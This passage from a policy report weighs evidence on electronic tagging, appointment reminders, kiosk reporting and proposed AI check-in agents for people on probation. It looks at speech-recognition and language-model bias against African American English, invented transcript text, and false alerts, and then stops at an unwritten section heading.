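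Other results also count against the idea that closer monitoring sends more people back to prison. In New South Wales, tagged men on parole were about 7 percentage points less likely to return to custody than untagged men. In the English tagging scheme for theft and robbery, tagged and untagged men had almost identical recall rates, even though most recalls there are for breaking licence conditions.

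### Why the results differ

The effect of tagging may depend partly on what restrictions the untagged group was already under. Everyone in the earlier Florida study was confined to home, so the tag helped enforce a rule that officers were already trying to enforce by other means. It may have deterred some people from going out and helped others show they were home when an officer doubted it. In Cook County, tagged people were also placed under house arrest, a restriction that people on plain release didn't have and so couldn't break.

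This can't be the whole explanation, because tagged curfews in England and Wales also added a restriction, yet tagged people on community orders received fewer warning letters. Having to be home at night may have helped them turn up for appointments the next morning. A new rule could reduce other breaches if it gives someone's day more structure, or cause them if it gets in the way of a job or a hostel place.

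The response to a breach matters at least as much as how closely people are monitored. Two agencies could use the same tag and receive the same number of alerts, but send very different numbers of people to jail. In New South Wales, an alert could be resolved by a phone call, after which the wearer turned back. In San Francisco, most flat batteries apparently led to a warning. In South Australia, breaching bail is itself an offence, and in Cook County an unauthorised trip could lead to an escape charge.

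In 2011, North Carolina sharply limited judges' power to send people on probation to prison for technical violations such as failing to pay fees. Rose (2021) used the change to estimate that about 40% of the rule-breakers whom the old rules would have imprisoned went on to commit crimes.

A 40% reoffending rate is high enough that technical violations evidently help identify people at risk, so a state that ignores them will have some additional crime. But prison was unnecessary for the other 60%, at least for preventing crime in that period. Before the reform, Black people on probation were about a third more likely than white people to go to prison for breaking rules. The reform closed this gap without much widening the gap in reoffending, which suggests that many of the Black people imprisoned under the old rules had posed little risk.

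Rose's 40% applies to violations that officers found by ordinary means. If monitoring reveals many more violations, the additional ones may be less serious, and a smaller share of the people involved may be heading for a new crime. In the curfew example, officers might mostly have caught people who were out night after night, while the tags would also catch people who had come home late once or twice. If the court still revoked supervision for half of everyone caught, it would be imprisoning people on weaker evidence of danger than before, even though its policy had not changed.

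### Questions instead of tags

None of these studies used a conversational agent to supervise people, and a tag is an imperfect comparison. An agent that asked about someone's week would find out about different things from a tag, such as a drink at a wedding or a few nights at a girlfriend's flat. It would resemble intensive supervision more than GPS monitoring, and the RAND and Philadelphia experiments suggest that frequent contact can expose many more violations without preventing crime. But if people learned to give bland answers, an agent might detect less than an officer does in one good conversation a month.

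Using an agent would also add rules, such as required chats. The man in San Francisco who missed the sheriff's calls because he could not charge his phone would have missed a required chat too. But an agent that kept messages would have helped the man who moved hotels, because he could have proved that he had given a week's notice.

The agency would still have to decide what to do about the wedding drink. If the agent told an officer about it and the officer was free to let it go, the extra detection might lead only to a conversation. If policy required a violation report for every admitted drink, more people could go to prison even if nobody drank more than before.

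## Do automated check-ins and reminders work?

Missing an appointment is a violation, and text reminders are fairly good at preventing it. There is less evidence on replacing some officer meetings with a kiosk or phone line, but it is mostly reassuring for low-risk people. There is very little evidence on software that asks people about their lives and reports their answers. Reminders do neither, so their success is weak evidence that a supervision agent would work.

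### Reminding people to turn up

In New York City, people who miss court over a low-level offence can face an arrest warrant. Fishbane, Ouss and Shah tested text reminders and a redesigned summons form that made the important details easier to see (*Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court*, 2020). These changes cut missed court dates by 13% to 21% and led to 30,000 fewer warrants over three years. The text-message trial covered 20,000 people, according to J-PAL's *Text Message Reminders Decreased Failure to Appear in Court*.

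Fishbane and colleagues suspected that many people miss court by mistake, without weighing the penalty. If so, harsher penalties would do little for someone who has lost track of the date, and a text reminder might be enough.

Being able to reply to reminders may not add much. In another trial, with more than 30,000 defendants, one group received text reminders and another could also text back and forth with court staff. Both groups did about equally well, missing 39% fewer court dates than people who got no texts. Although the trial didn't test a chatbot, its result is a reason not to assume that conversation works better than a plain message.

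*Automated Reminders Reduce Incarceration for Missed Court Dates* (2023) reports a randomised trial in Santa Clara County, California, in which people who got text reminders were less likely to be jailed for missing court. Other court trials have been less encouraging. In one, reminders made no significant difference to jail bookings, and in another, people who got texts had a slightly higher rate of warrants, though that could have been chance. Some of these trials were probably too small to detect a modest benefit.

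The main trial in probation and parole took place in Arkansas, where people were missing about 30% of their appointments. Hastings, Thomas and colleagues followed 3,470 people with 14,135 appointments between October 2018 and April 2019 (*Reducing Missed Appointments for Probation and Parole Supervision*, 2021). They randomly assigned people to four groups of about 870, according to CrimeSolutions, a US government site that rates criminal justice programmes.

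| Reminder | Effect on no-shows and cancellations |
|---|---|
| None | Comparison group |
| One text, two days before | No significant difference |
| One text, the day before | Significantly fewer of both |
| Two texts, four days and one day before | Significantly fewer of both |

Hastings and colleagues report that a text sent the day before an appointment cut no-shows by 29% and cancellations by 21%. A text sent two days ahead had no statistically significant effect, but that doesn't prove it is useless or that the two reminders differ. When Arkansas later sent the day-before text to everyone still under supervision, they missed 30% fewer appointments than the original comparison group. This result is encouraging, but it compares different periods.

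Hastings worked for the company that supplied the software. A press release from that company and its texting partner reported a 43% fall in no-shows, and the Santa Clara paper also gives over 40% for the Arkansas trial. The 29% in the journal article is safer to cite.

Results from other agencies are in a similar range. In Santa Barbara County, California, people on probation who received texts were "70% more likely to show up", according to the NYU Marron Institute's *Text Message Probation Appointment Reminders*. The 70% probably refers to odds, because an attendance rate that was already 70%, as in Arkansas, couldn't rise by 70%. If the odds rose by 70%, attendance would go from 70% to about 80%, and people would miss about a third fewer appointments. Recidiviz, which makes software for corrections agencies, advertises a 25% reduction in missed appointments on its product page *Supervision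 Tasks*. That is plausible, but the page doesn't explain how the company got the figure.

Fewer missed appointments should mean fewer violations. The Reason Foundation, an American think tank, cites an analysis from Michigan in which failure to report made up over 33% of recorded parole violations. If reminders cut those by 30%, they would remove about a tenth of all violations. The effect on revocations could be smaller, because people whose supervision is revoked over missed appointments may have missed many, and may have more serious problems than forgetfulness. Hastings and colleagues suggest that reminders could substantially reduce imprisonment for technical violations, but they measured attendance rather than imprisonment.

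Better attendance does not necessarily mean less crime. CrimeSolutions rates reminders, bonds and supervision before trial, taken together, as promising for getting people to court but ineffective at reducing arrests. An appointment can still be worth keeping for other reasons, especially one with a doctor or counsellor. RTI International's *Just Appointment Nudging For Behavioral Health Care* (2024) describes a randomised trial of automated reminders for people on probation who have behavioural health appointments. The researchers stress that the system must update appointment details every day to avoid sending outdated information.

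### Fewer meetings for low-risk people

The best test of reduced contact comes from Philadelphia. In *Low-intensity community supervision for low-risk offenders*, Barnes, Ahlman and colleagues (2010) randomly assigned 1,559 people on probation or parole to ordinary supervision or a low-contact caseload. People on the low-contact caseload were due to visit the office every six months and report by phone in between. People under ordinary supervision were supposed to visit monthly but averaged only 4.5 visits a year, compared with 2.4 for the low-contact group. Officers with low-contact caseloads averaged 323 active clients, compared with 135 for the other officers.

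| Within one year | Low contact | Ordinary supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Any new criminal charge | 16.0% | 15.0% |
| Charge for a serious offence | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Time in the local jail | 15.0% | 16.5% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The researchers later extended the follow-up to 18 months and again found no increase in offending.

This is good evidence, but it doesn't prove that cutting contact is harmless. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that the true effect on new charges could be anywhere from a drop of about 2.6 percentage points to a rise of 4.6. Barnes and colleagues say only that they found no evidence of danger. About 18% of the low-contact group were also found to be ineligible and stayed with or returned to ordinary officers, and only 36% spent the whole year on the low-contact caseload, partly because many sentences ended. Both would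 tend to make the two groups look more alike.

A statistical model selected low-risk people, defined as those it predicted would not be charged with murder, attempted murder, aggravated assault, robbery or a sexual offence within two years. They were about 41 on average, and nearly 29% had previously faced such a charge. The results may not apply to younger people or to agencies that define low risk differently.

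The results of automated check-ins also depend on what they replace. The Philadelphia meetings lasted about 15 minutes and followed a checklist, sometimes after hours of waiting among other people on probation. Barnes and colleagues point out that the wait could do harm by making someone miss a day's work or putting them in bad company. Kelly's main worry is the loss of a trusted officer, which is very different from losing two such visits a year.

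In Philadelphia, no machine replaced the missing visits. The result supports the case for automated check-ins because it suggests that officers can safely see some people less often. But if low-risk people do just as well with fewer visits and an occasional phone call, an agency could free up its officers without buying an AI agent.

### Kiosks and phone lines

New York City assigned up to 70% of people on probation to low-intensity supervision, under which they reported once a month to a kiosk resembling a cash machine instead of meeting an officer. They answered questions about their contact details, work and new arrests, which took around four minutes. Anyone with a problem to report had to see an officer before leaving.

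Arrests of low-risk people fell after the city fully introduced the kiosks between 2003 and 2006. Barnes and colleagues rightly give the drop little weight, because nobody compared the kiosk users with similar people who still saw officers, so arrests might have fallen anyway.

Crosse, Harmon and colleagues (2015), in *Multi-jurisdiction Research on Automated Reporting Systems*, compared kiosk reporting with officer supervision at six probation offices in a large urban county. At one office, staff selected similar low-risk people for kiosk and officer supervision over the same period. At the other five, the researchers compared kiosk users with people whom officers had supervised before the offices had kiosks. After adjusting for differences between the groups, they found no significant difference in violations, or in rearrests within six months, in either comparison.

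The study followed people for only six months, and they were especially unlikely to get into trouble. They had the lowest risk and needs scores, had committed no violent offence in the previous five years, and had already spent about two years on probation on average. Staff may also have chosen people for the kiosk partly because they seemed reliable. The study supports using kiosks for people who are already doing well, but provides little evidence about people in their first month out of prison.

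Crosse and colleagues also compared kiosks with an automated phone line in another state. Rearrest rates were similar for the two groups, but people who had to use a kiosk were more likely to fail to report. Travel is a likely reason, since people have to get to a kiosk but can call from anywhere. The agency assigned people to the phone line at random in four of its five regions, and the result held when the researchers left out the fifth.

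The National Institute of Justice's *Automated Kiosks Can help Community Supervision Agencies Manage High caseloads* (2017) summarises the whole project as showing "little to no difference" in important outcomes, including violations. That summary leaves out the difference in failures to report, which matters a lot to someone who could be sanctioned for failing to report. A phone-based agent would presumably share the phone line's advantage, but so would a much simpler system.

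Crosse and colleagues found that, at the agencies they visited, kiosk reporting tended to cost less than 10% as much to run as meetings with an officer, and automated phone reporting cost even less. The capacity argument therefore supports cheap, basic check-ins like these at least as well as conversational ones.

### Remote supervision during the pandemic

In March 2020, New York City released nearly 300 people from its Rikers Island jails to finish their sentences at home. Staff from three non-profit agencies checked in with them remotely every day and helped them find food, housing and work. The daily contact with staff, though remote, makes this almost the opposite of the kiosk programme.

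Wada and Pooler (2026), in *Community Supervision as a Jail Reduction Strategy*, matched 293 of these released people with 293 others whom courts had sentenced to jail in 2018. Within two years of sentencing, police had rearrested 48% of the released group and 50% of the matched group, a difference that was not statistically significant. The matched group lived through a different period, before the pandemic changed daily life and policing. Wada and Pooler also didn't know when people in that group left jail, so the two groups may have spent different amounts of time at risk of arrest.

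Even a perfect match would have compared remote supervision only with jail, not with meeting an officer in person. The programme does show that daily remote contact can work in practice. Of the 268 people who completed intake, 88% were meeting the check-in requirement when their sentences ended. Another 28 never made contact, yet only one of them went back to custody. If the system had automatically sought a warrant after several missed check-ins, most of those 28 might have returned to jail.

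### When a machine asks the questions

The closest thing to a controlled trial of a supervision agent is a Swedish study of an automated phone line (Andersson and colleagues, 2020). The system called 108 people every day for their first 30 days after leaving prison and asked about topics such as their mood and drinking. For the treatment group, it resembled both a coach and a monitor. People immediately got feedback and a recommendation based on their answers, and their probation officers got a daily report by email.

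By the end of the month, the treatment group reported less drinking, anxiety and depression than the control group, according to CrimeSolutions. This is promising for automated feedback, but people who knew that an officer would see their answers had a reason to underreport their drinking, so the reports could have improved more than the behaviour did. Both groups got the daily calls, so the trial couldn't show whether the questioning itself helped or harmed anyone.

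Vasiljevic, Öjehagen and Andersson, in *Incremental validity of ambulatory assessment of acute dynamic risk*, used 30 days of automated calls to study whether changes in people's answers helped predict how soon they would reoffend over the next year. The answer is useful for building an alert system, but it doesn't show whether the calls reduce reoffending.

American researchers have also tested a computer programme to motivate people on probation to start drug or alcohol treatment. *The comparative costs of implementing in-person and computerized interventions* (Cowell, Zarkin and colleagues, 2015) describes their trial, which compared the programme with an in-person interview and with a control group. *Social support quality and availability affects risk behaviors in offenders* used data from 330 participants, who had all started probation in the previous 30 days and had recently drunk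 heavily or used drugs. The trial shows that researchers can randomly assign people on probation to a human or a machine, even near the start of a sentence. But a programme that encourages people to enter treatment has a much narrower task than an agent that supervises them for a year.

None of these systems was a language-model chatbot. The published accounts of chatbots and coaches such as Fred and PARCA don't compare users' arrests, violations or time in custody with those of a similar group of non-users, though a controlled trial of another product may exist.

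### Why engagement is a poor substitute

Companies often report how much people use their software and how much they like it. Suppose an agency offers a coaching app to 100 people. Sixty keep using it, and police arrest six of them within a year. The other 40 stop using it, and police arrest 12 of them. The company could truthfully say that regular users had a third of the arrest rate of people who stopped. But if police would have arrested the same 18 people without the app, it had no effect on arrests. People with a steady job and a working phone may find it easier both to keep using an app and to avoid arrest.

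Engagement is even less informative about whether check-ins work when people are required to respond. Someone who will get a warning for ignoring messages may answer every one despite resenting them. If the software reports to an officer, high engagement could lead to more revocations.

Figures from customer service have a similar weakness. CJTTEC cites an American cable company whose chatbot handled 83% of its online chats and dealt with forgotten usernames and passwords 50% faster than staff did. Customers know within minutes whether they can log in, but it takes longer to tell whether a conversation about a lost hostel place helped someone avoid prison.

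Satisfaction is worth measuring because people who hate a tool may stop answering it honestly, but it doesn't show whether the tool works. Someone might enjoy a coaching chatbot that never asks him anything difficult, and officers might like a check-in that saves them an hour but fails to identify people who are about to lose their homes.

### A trial of an AI agent

A useful trial would have to separate the effect of the AI from the effects of reminders and of fewer meetings. It could do this by randomly assigning low-risk people to four groups.

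| Group | Officer meetings | Contact between meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary supervision | Usual number | Text reminders |
| Basic check-in | Half as many | Text reminders and a short fixed questionnaire |
| Reporting agent | Half as many | Text reminders and an AI agent that asks the questions and reports to the officer |
| Private coach | Half as many | Text reminders, the fixed questionnaire and an AI coach that reports only emergencies |

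Everyone would get reminders, so their effect would not be mistaken for the AI's. Comparing the basic check-in with ordinary supervision would show whether people can safely have fewer meetings. If the reporting agent did no better than the basic check-in, an agency would have little reason to pay for the agent. Testing the private coach would show whether people benefit from AI support when they can speak without an officer reading everything they say.

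Researchers should use arrests for new crimes and days in custody as the main outcomes, and always count arrests separately from technical violations. They should also record how staff discovered each violation and confidentially interview a random sample from every group, so that they can tell whether a higher number of recorded violations reflects more rule-breaking or better detection.

The trial would have to be large. Suppose 15% of people under ordinary supervision face a new charge within a year, as in Philadelphia, and the agency wants to rule out a rise of more than three percentage points. It would need about 2,200 people in each group, or nearly 9,000 in all, to have an 80% chance of doing so if there is really no difference. That is almost six times as many as in the Philadelphia trial, so several agencies would probably have to take part. A smaller trial could detect a large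 benefit but would be unlikely to rule out a modest harm.

A trial could sensibly last two years, with one year of supervision under the assigned arrangement and one of follow-up. The second year would show whether any benefit faded once supervision ended, as seems to have happened with tagged curfews on community orders. Researchers should count everyone in the group they were first assigned to, including people who never open the app and people whom officers move back to ordinary supervision.

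The trial should also involve many officers, all following the same written rules for responding to missed check-ins and admitted breaches. In Philadelphia, only two officers handled the low-contact caseloads, so their personalities could have affected the result. The agency should either keep the same version of the language model for the whole year or record which one each person used, because the results would combine two different products if the supplier replaced the model halfway through.

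## How an AI agent could misread a person

Suppose a man on probation in Atlanta does his weekly check-in by phone from a bus stop, and an AI agent asks how things are at home. "My brother be comin' by," he says. "He clean now." He pauses for several seconds while a bus pulls out. "I'm jus' tired. I'm done with all that."

The man speaks African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. "Be comin'" means that his brother visits regularly, and "he clean" means that his brother is off drugs. The last sentence could mean that the man has given up drugs himself, that he is fed up with supervision and about to stop reporting, or that he is thinking of killing himself. For now, we will assume that he has given up drugs and is tired because he works nights.

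Before an officer sees what a person said in a check-in, software has to turn the speech into text, interpret it, decide whether it signals a risk and write a summary. Researchers have tested software on similar tasks, but mostly using volunteers reading aloud, recorded interviews or made-up messages, so applying their results to probation check-ins is an inference.

### Turning speech into text

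When a person speaks to an AI agent from a noisy place such as a bus, the noise may cause more errors than their accent. The Irish Courts Service tested an AI transcription system on recordings from courthouses around the country and found that poor audio mattered far more than regional accents, according to TheStory.ie's *Courts Service tested €170,000 AI transcription system* (2026). A manual check of more than 30,000 words found 585 errors. The service calls this an error rate of 2.2%, although 585 in 30,000 is slightly under 2%. Either figure is low, but it is an average across all speakers, and the rate could be much higher for some of them.

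Tests that compare groups of speakers are less reassuring. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) ran nine speech recognition models on about 43,000 recordings. In one part, Americans from different ethnic groups read the same sentences aloud, and all nine models made the most errors on Black speakers. The most accurate model had a word error rate (wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken) of 8.45% for Black speakers and 2.79% for white speakers.

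In 2020, researchers found that five commercial speech recognition systems made about twice as many errors for Black speakers as for white ones. Developers have since built speech recognition on large language models, which raised the worry that software trained mostly on standard written English would widen the gap. Ginjala and colleagues found no sign that it had. They also found that the gap can be misleading by itself. The older model Whisper large-v3 had error rates of 10.25% for Black speakers and 9.42% for white speakers, a difference that was not statistically significant, but an agency that chose it for its fairness would get worse transcripts for both groups than it could from other models.

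That comparison could not measure the effect of dialect grammar because everyone read the same sentences. Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, measured it in 10,036 utterances from interviews with 223 African American speakers. Dropping "is" or "are", as in "he clean now", raised the error rate for the whole utterance. Shortening the end of a word, as in "jus'", mostly caused errors in that word alone. When a speaker did both, the effects added up but did not make each other worse.

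Larger or better-trained versions of the same software made fewer errors overall, but they didn't consistently reduce the effect of either feature. The five systems were small or old, and more than a third of the utterances came from 1960s recordings, so a current product might do better. Some of the errors may also be harmless. For example, if the software writes "he's clean now", it has added a word but kept the meaning.

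Other errors change the meaning. Mojarad and Tang cite earlier research in which "be comin'" could be transcribed as "became". If a man says "my brother be comin' by", meaning that his brother visits regularly, the transcript could read "my brother became by". A language model might correct that to "my brother came by", and the officer would learn of only one visit. This matters if the man has been told to avoid his brother.

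Waiting for better software may not solve the problem. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. For each set, they compared the error rate for a standard accent with the rate for the accent that had the most errors. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish against southern British English, to 26 points, for Vietnamese-accented against mainstream American English. The gap narrowed significantly over time in only two of the eight sets, and in the set with Irish speakers it widened again with the latest releases.

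These figures are for the worst-served accent in each set, so the typical gap is smaller. The Irish court result shows that a system can do well with local speakers. But newer systems are not reliably more accurate. For one group, the error rate rose by 65 points from one system to the next, which came from a different developer.

### Words that nobody said

The man's pause creates another risk, because many speech recognition models produce text by predicting likely words from the sound and may generate a fluent sentence even when there is little speech.

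Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, tested whether Whisper invents words when no one is speaking. Whisper is a free speech recognition model from OpenAI that people still download about 4.6 million times a month. The large-v3 version wrote words for 26 of 42 clips of background noise from an empty room, and retraining cut that to one. Retraining helped less on other real recordings without speech, which are closer to the noise at a bus stop. The share of those with invented words fell from 99.9% to 47.8%. Developers can also add a filter that detects whether anyone is speaking, so a finished product may do better than the model alone.

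Many of the invented phrases are stock ones such as "thank you for watching", which an officer would probably recognise as a mistake, but others are more dangerous. In a 2024 study that Zolkepli describes, Koenecke and colleagues ran Whisper on more than 13,000 clips from a research collection on aphasia, a disorder that affects language. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and 38% of these were harmful, for example because they described violence. Invented phrases were more common when the speaker paused for longer.

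Newer speech recognition designs seem less prone to adding words that nobody said. In tests by Ginjala and colleagues, Whisper large-v3 transcribed "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys", read in an Indian accent, as "perhaps we should just go and see what happens". The words it added equaled 9.62% of the words spoken for Indian accents, compared with 0.96% for American accents. The five models built on large language models all stayed below 3.1% on the same Indian-accented recordings.

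Silence in a recording can also cause many more transcription errors for some accents than for others. When Ginjala and colleagues added enough silence to make recordings a quarter longer, the smallest Whisper model's error rate roughly quadrupled for African accents and barely changed for Canadian ones.

Giving transcription software background information about the speaker can increase its errors. *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026) reports tests on dysarthric speech, which is slurred or weak because the speaker has trouble controlling the muscles used to speak. Without background information, 2.6% of the best model's transcripts had more errors than there were spoken words. When the researchers added a clinical description of the speaker, that rose to 8.3%, and another model reached 17.5%. Some of the bad transcripts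 included stumbles that the description mentioned but the speaker had not made, while others were refusals or rambling paraphrases.

An agency might similarly give its AI agent the man's drug history to help it make sense of his answers. If the bus then drowned out a word, the history could make the agent more likely to guess a drug-related one. This is speculative, because a case file differs from a clinical description. But an officer would find an invented sentence especially hard to spot if it fitted the man's history.

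### From the words to a risk label

A language model still has to interpret even a perfect transcript, and the man's dialect can affect the result again. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) gave 19 models, including GPT-5, pairs of short texts with the same content, one in standard American English and the other in African American English. He then asked the models yes-or-no questions about the texts.

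| Question | Models that shifted in this direction for African American English | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Is the message angry? | 19 of 19, towards yes | 15 points |
| Is the message toxic? | 18 of 19, towards yes | 9 points |
| Is the writer self-disciplined? | 16 of 19, towards no | 15 points |

The questions about anger and toxicity used only 20 pairs of messages, and the shift on anger was statistically significant for only nine of the 19 models individually. Törnberg also added dialect features to the messages systematically, so they may contain more of them than people's ordinary writing does. Still, the shift on anger went in the same direction for all 19 models, from nine organisations in the United States, Europe and China. Switching supplier therefore looks like a poor remedy, although companies have released newer models since.

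Removing the man's name from the transcript probably wouldn't help much either. In a separate experiment, Törnberg changed only the names in short biographies. On average, models called people with Black names aggressive about one percentage point more often. All 19 models were more likely to call people hireable if they had Black names, but less likely if they wrote in African American English. A supplier that tested its agent only by swapping names could conclude that the agent treated Black users fairly and miss the larger effect of dialect.

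*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) describes a similar pattern in models from ten institutional and national settings. The models associated African American English with words such as "shady" and "aggressive". Neither that work nor Törnberg's tested models on judging probation risk. But an agent that classed "I'm done with all that" as angry could easily then label the man as likely to stop reporting.

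Labels based partly on how a person speaks could affect how closely officers supervise them. The Independent Sentencing Review suggested using AI to help officers in England and Wales detect warning signs and adjust supervision levels, according to McClory-Tiarks and colleagues. If officers used AI this way, such a label would lead to more checks, and the software could misread those too.

A conversational agent has a clear advantage over a transcription tool because it can ask "Done with what?" If the man answers "The pills", most of the ambiguity disappears. But the agent would first have to treat his sentence as unclear, and he would have to trust the agent enough to explain.

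### The summary an officer reads

An officer with dozens of check-ins to review will probably read the summaries and listen to few of the recordings. The software might summarize this man's check-in as "Reports exhaustion and says he is done with everything. Possible suicidal ideation." Each change from what he said is small, but the summary replaces "all that" with "everything" and leaves out his brother's recovery.

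The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that studies AI and society, collected social workers' experiences of AI transcription tools. One social worker said a summary had "indicated that there was suicidal ideation" when the client had never mentioned it, according to Social Work Today. A single account can't show how common such mistakes are. The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* says the Ada Lovelace research has "many resonances with probation" and highlights how much social workers disagree about the tools' accuracy.

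The Ministry of Justice gives no error rate in its public account of Justice Transcribe. Officers say the tool has improved their records, but a few could still be badly wrong even if records are better on average. If one summary in 1,000 contained a serious error, the first 1.5 million would have included 1,500 such summaries, minus any that officers corrected.

A mistake can also resurface long afterwards. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues explain that the probation case system in England and Wales can search for notes with a similar meaning even when the wording differs. This helps officers find real warnings that someone phrased oddly, but a new officer who searched for self-harm two years later could also find the mistaken note that the man had suicidal thoughts.

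### When the software misses danger

Now suppose the man says the same words but means that he wants to die. The software could take "I'm done with all that" to mean he is done with drugs, congratulate him and send his officer a positive summary.

A 2025 Stanford study, cited in Adler's *Sympathy for the Robots*, found that several popular therapy chatbots routinely missed clear signs of suicidal thinking and responded with validation when a skilled person would have stepped in. A supervision agent could ask directly about suicide, which would probably catch some of what those chatbots missed. But someone who thinks a truthful answer will bring the police may say he is fine.

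Making software less likely to invent words can also make it more likely to miss real ones. One version of Whisper that Zolkepli tested, which its developers had trained partly on recordings without speech, wrote words for only 17% of the silent clips. But it also picked up only 41% of short spoken phrases, compared with 70% for the model it was based on. It might miss a quiet "I'm done" at the end of a call, for example. Zolkepli's own retraining avoided this trade-off by including recordings of people saying the phrases that Whisper tends to invent. The retrained model picked up 83% of the short phrases.

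Summaries can also leave out signs of danger. Social Work Today cites a study of long-term care records from an English local authority, in which some models consistently understated women's health problems and needs compared with men's. If an agent did the same with a woman on probation, her officer might not learn how badly she was coping.

Software may also fail to notice that someone else is controlling the answers. Suppose a woman checks in from home while a violent partner sits beside the phone and tells her what to say. Face comparison, such as the identity check in England and Wales, can confirm who she is but not whether she is free to speak. An officer who meets her alone in an office is more likely to find out, at least if she trusts the officer.

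Face comparison can accept the wrong person, which lets someone else do the check-in, or reject the right one, who then looks as if he has cheated. The Ministry of Justice gives no error rates by demographic group for its check, but even small differences would add up over a year. If the software wrongly rejected 1% of genuine faces in one group and 3% in another, and each check were independent, 41% of people in the first group and 79% in the second would be wrongly rejected at least once in 52 weekly check-ins.

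### Why most alerts could be false

An agent could be fairly accurate and still produce mostly false alerts, because few check-ins contain anything serious. Suppose 1% of 10,000 check-ins contain a real concern, and the agent flags 90% of those (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves alone 95% of the rest (its specificity). It would produce 90 true alerts and 495 false ones.

The agent flags 90 of the 100 real concerns and misses 10. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900 check-ins, or 495. Officers therefore get 585 alerts, and only about 15% of them point to a real concern. The table compares this case with two others, again using invented numbers.

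| Per 10,000 check-ins | Concerns flagged | Concerns missed | False alerts | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 90 | 10 | 495 | 15% |
| Stricter threshold (60% sensitivity, 99% specificity) | 60 | 40 | 99 | 38% |
| Original accuracy, but 10% hold a real concern | 900 | 100 | 450 | 67% |

A stricter threshold spares officers about 400 false alerts, but the agent then misses 40 people with a real concern instead of 10. Missing 30 more people is tolerable if they are behind on paperwork but not if they are suicidal, so it makes little sense to use the same threshold for every kind of concern.

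The last row complicates the argument that agencies should use automated check-ins mainly for lower-risk people. The same software gives much more trustworthy alerts in a group where serious concerns are common. Lower-risk people may be the safest to see less often, but alerts about them are also the most likely to be false.

### Why the same people would get the false alerts

With a specificity of 95%, someone with nothing to report would get an average of 2.6 false alerts over 52 weekly check-ins. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alert would be 93%.

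Real errors wouldn't be independent, because the man at the bus stop has the same voice and dialect every week, and probably the same phone. If the software has trouble with "he clean now" in March, it probably will in April too. Someone who pauses often because of a brain injury, or who can only call from a noisy hostel, would have similarly persistent problems.

Suppose 1,000 people check in weekly and none of them has anything to report. The software wrongly flags 2% of check-ins from 900 of them and 32% from the other 100, whose speech it handles badly. The overall false-alert rate is 5%, so the supplier can advertise a specificity of 95%. About 35% of the larger group go a year without a false alert. The other 100 people average nearly 17 each, or about one every three weeks, and account for 64% of the total.

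Five alerts about the same man are little better evidence than one if they all come from the same trouble interpreting his speech, though an officer might reasonably think otherwise. Checking the alert with a second model may not help much either. Törnberg found that all 19 of the models he tested were biased in the same direction on anger, so two models could agree and both be wrong.

Missed signs of danger could cluster in the same way. If the software regularly garbles what a man says, it may flag him when he is fine and also miss a request for help.

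### Officers misread people too

Adler, of the Center for Justice Innovation, thinks that many complaints about AI in helping roles apply equally to people. He says clinicians often treat agitation, withdrawal and suspicion of institutions as symptoms of illness, when they may be a rational response to losing a home or having children taken away. He thinks a chatbot trained on clinicians' writing will tend to repeat this mistake. Either an officer or an AI agent could write "low mood" in the file of a tired man who works nights.

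People are also prejudiced about dialect. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* treats the bias in language models as a copy of prejudice that researchers had already documented in housing markets. In North Carolina, human officers and judges produced a racial gap in imprisonment for rule-breaking, which a 2011 reform closed. That gap makes it hard to treat their judgement as a neutral standard, though it doesn't prove that officers misunderstood what anyone said.

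Adler gives no error rate for officers, and evidence on housing discrimination and prison decisions can't establish one for check-ins. His argument is a good reason not to compare AI with a perfect officer, but it can't show that an agent would do as well as an ordinary officer.

An officer who has known the man for a year has an advantage because she may know that he works nights and that he says "all that" to mean pills. A new officer with a heavy caseload may know neither, and if she mishears him in a meeting, there may be no recording to correct her. An agent can at least keep the recording and ask the same follow-up question every week. But a fault in the agent could affect everyone in the state who talks like him, rather than only the people on one officer's caseload.

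Researchers could compare officers and an AI agent directly. They could ask each speaker in a set of recorded check-ins, in confidence, what he meant, then play the recordings to both the officers and the agent and count the false alarms and missed concerns of each, separately for each dialect.

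## What happens after an agent raises an alert

Whether a misread check-in does any harm depends on what staff do next. If an agent flags the tired man at the bus stop as suicidal, an officer might ring him, learn that he works nights and close the alert. A busier officer might pass the alert straight to the police. The best evidence on what follows such mistakes comes from GPS tags, which have sent agencies very large numbers of false alerts.

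### The steps from an alert to prison

| Step | Who usually decides | How easily staff can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Software, using thresholds the agency has set | Easily, though it may stay on file |
| Review | Monitoring centre or supervising officer | Easily |
| Contact | Monitoring centre or supervising officer | Fairly easily, unless a call at work reveals the person's record |
| Warning | Supervising officer | Fairly easily, though a later officer may count it as a previous breach |
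| Warrant | Judge, parole authority or, in some places, corrections staff | With difficulty once police have it |
| Detention | Police or corrections staff, then a judge or parole authority | Release ends it, but doesn't restore a lost job or room |
| Revocation | Judge or parole authority, or officials in the case of recall | Usually only through an appeal or a new decision to release |

Staff can correct most mistakes easily at the contact stage. WGBH's *Electronic Shackles* (2020) describes Joseph Labriola, a 75-year-old on parole in Massachusetts, who was in a second-hand shop when a state worker rang to say that his tag had lost its signal. He went out to the car park in his wheelchair to reconnect it. He had missed the warning light because he hid the tag under his trouser leg. The call embarrassed him, but the matter seems to have ended there.

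A warrant is different, because police may make the arrest before anyone works out that the tag was at fault. Even a short time in jail can make someone lose a job, a home or the care of their children, as the law professor Cecelia Klingele points out in the Wisconsin Center for Investigative Journalism's *State GPS Monitoring Has Huge Problems*. The steps don't always follow the order in the table. Wisconsin's corrections department can hold a tagged person in jail for up to three working days, and sometimes longer, while it is still investigating an alleged violation.

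### Lost signals in Wisconsin

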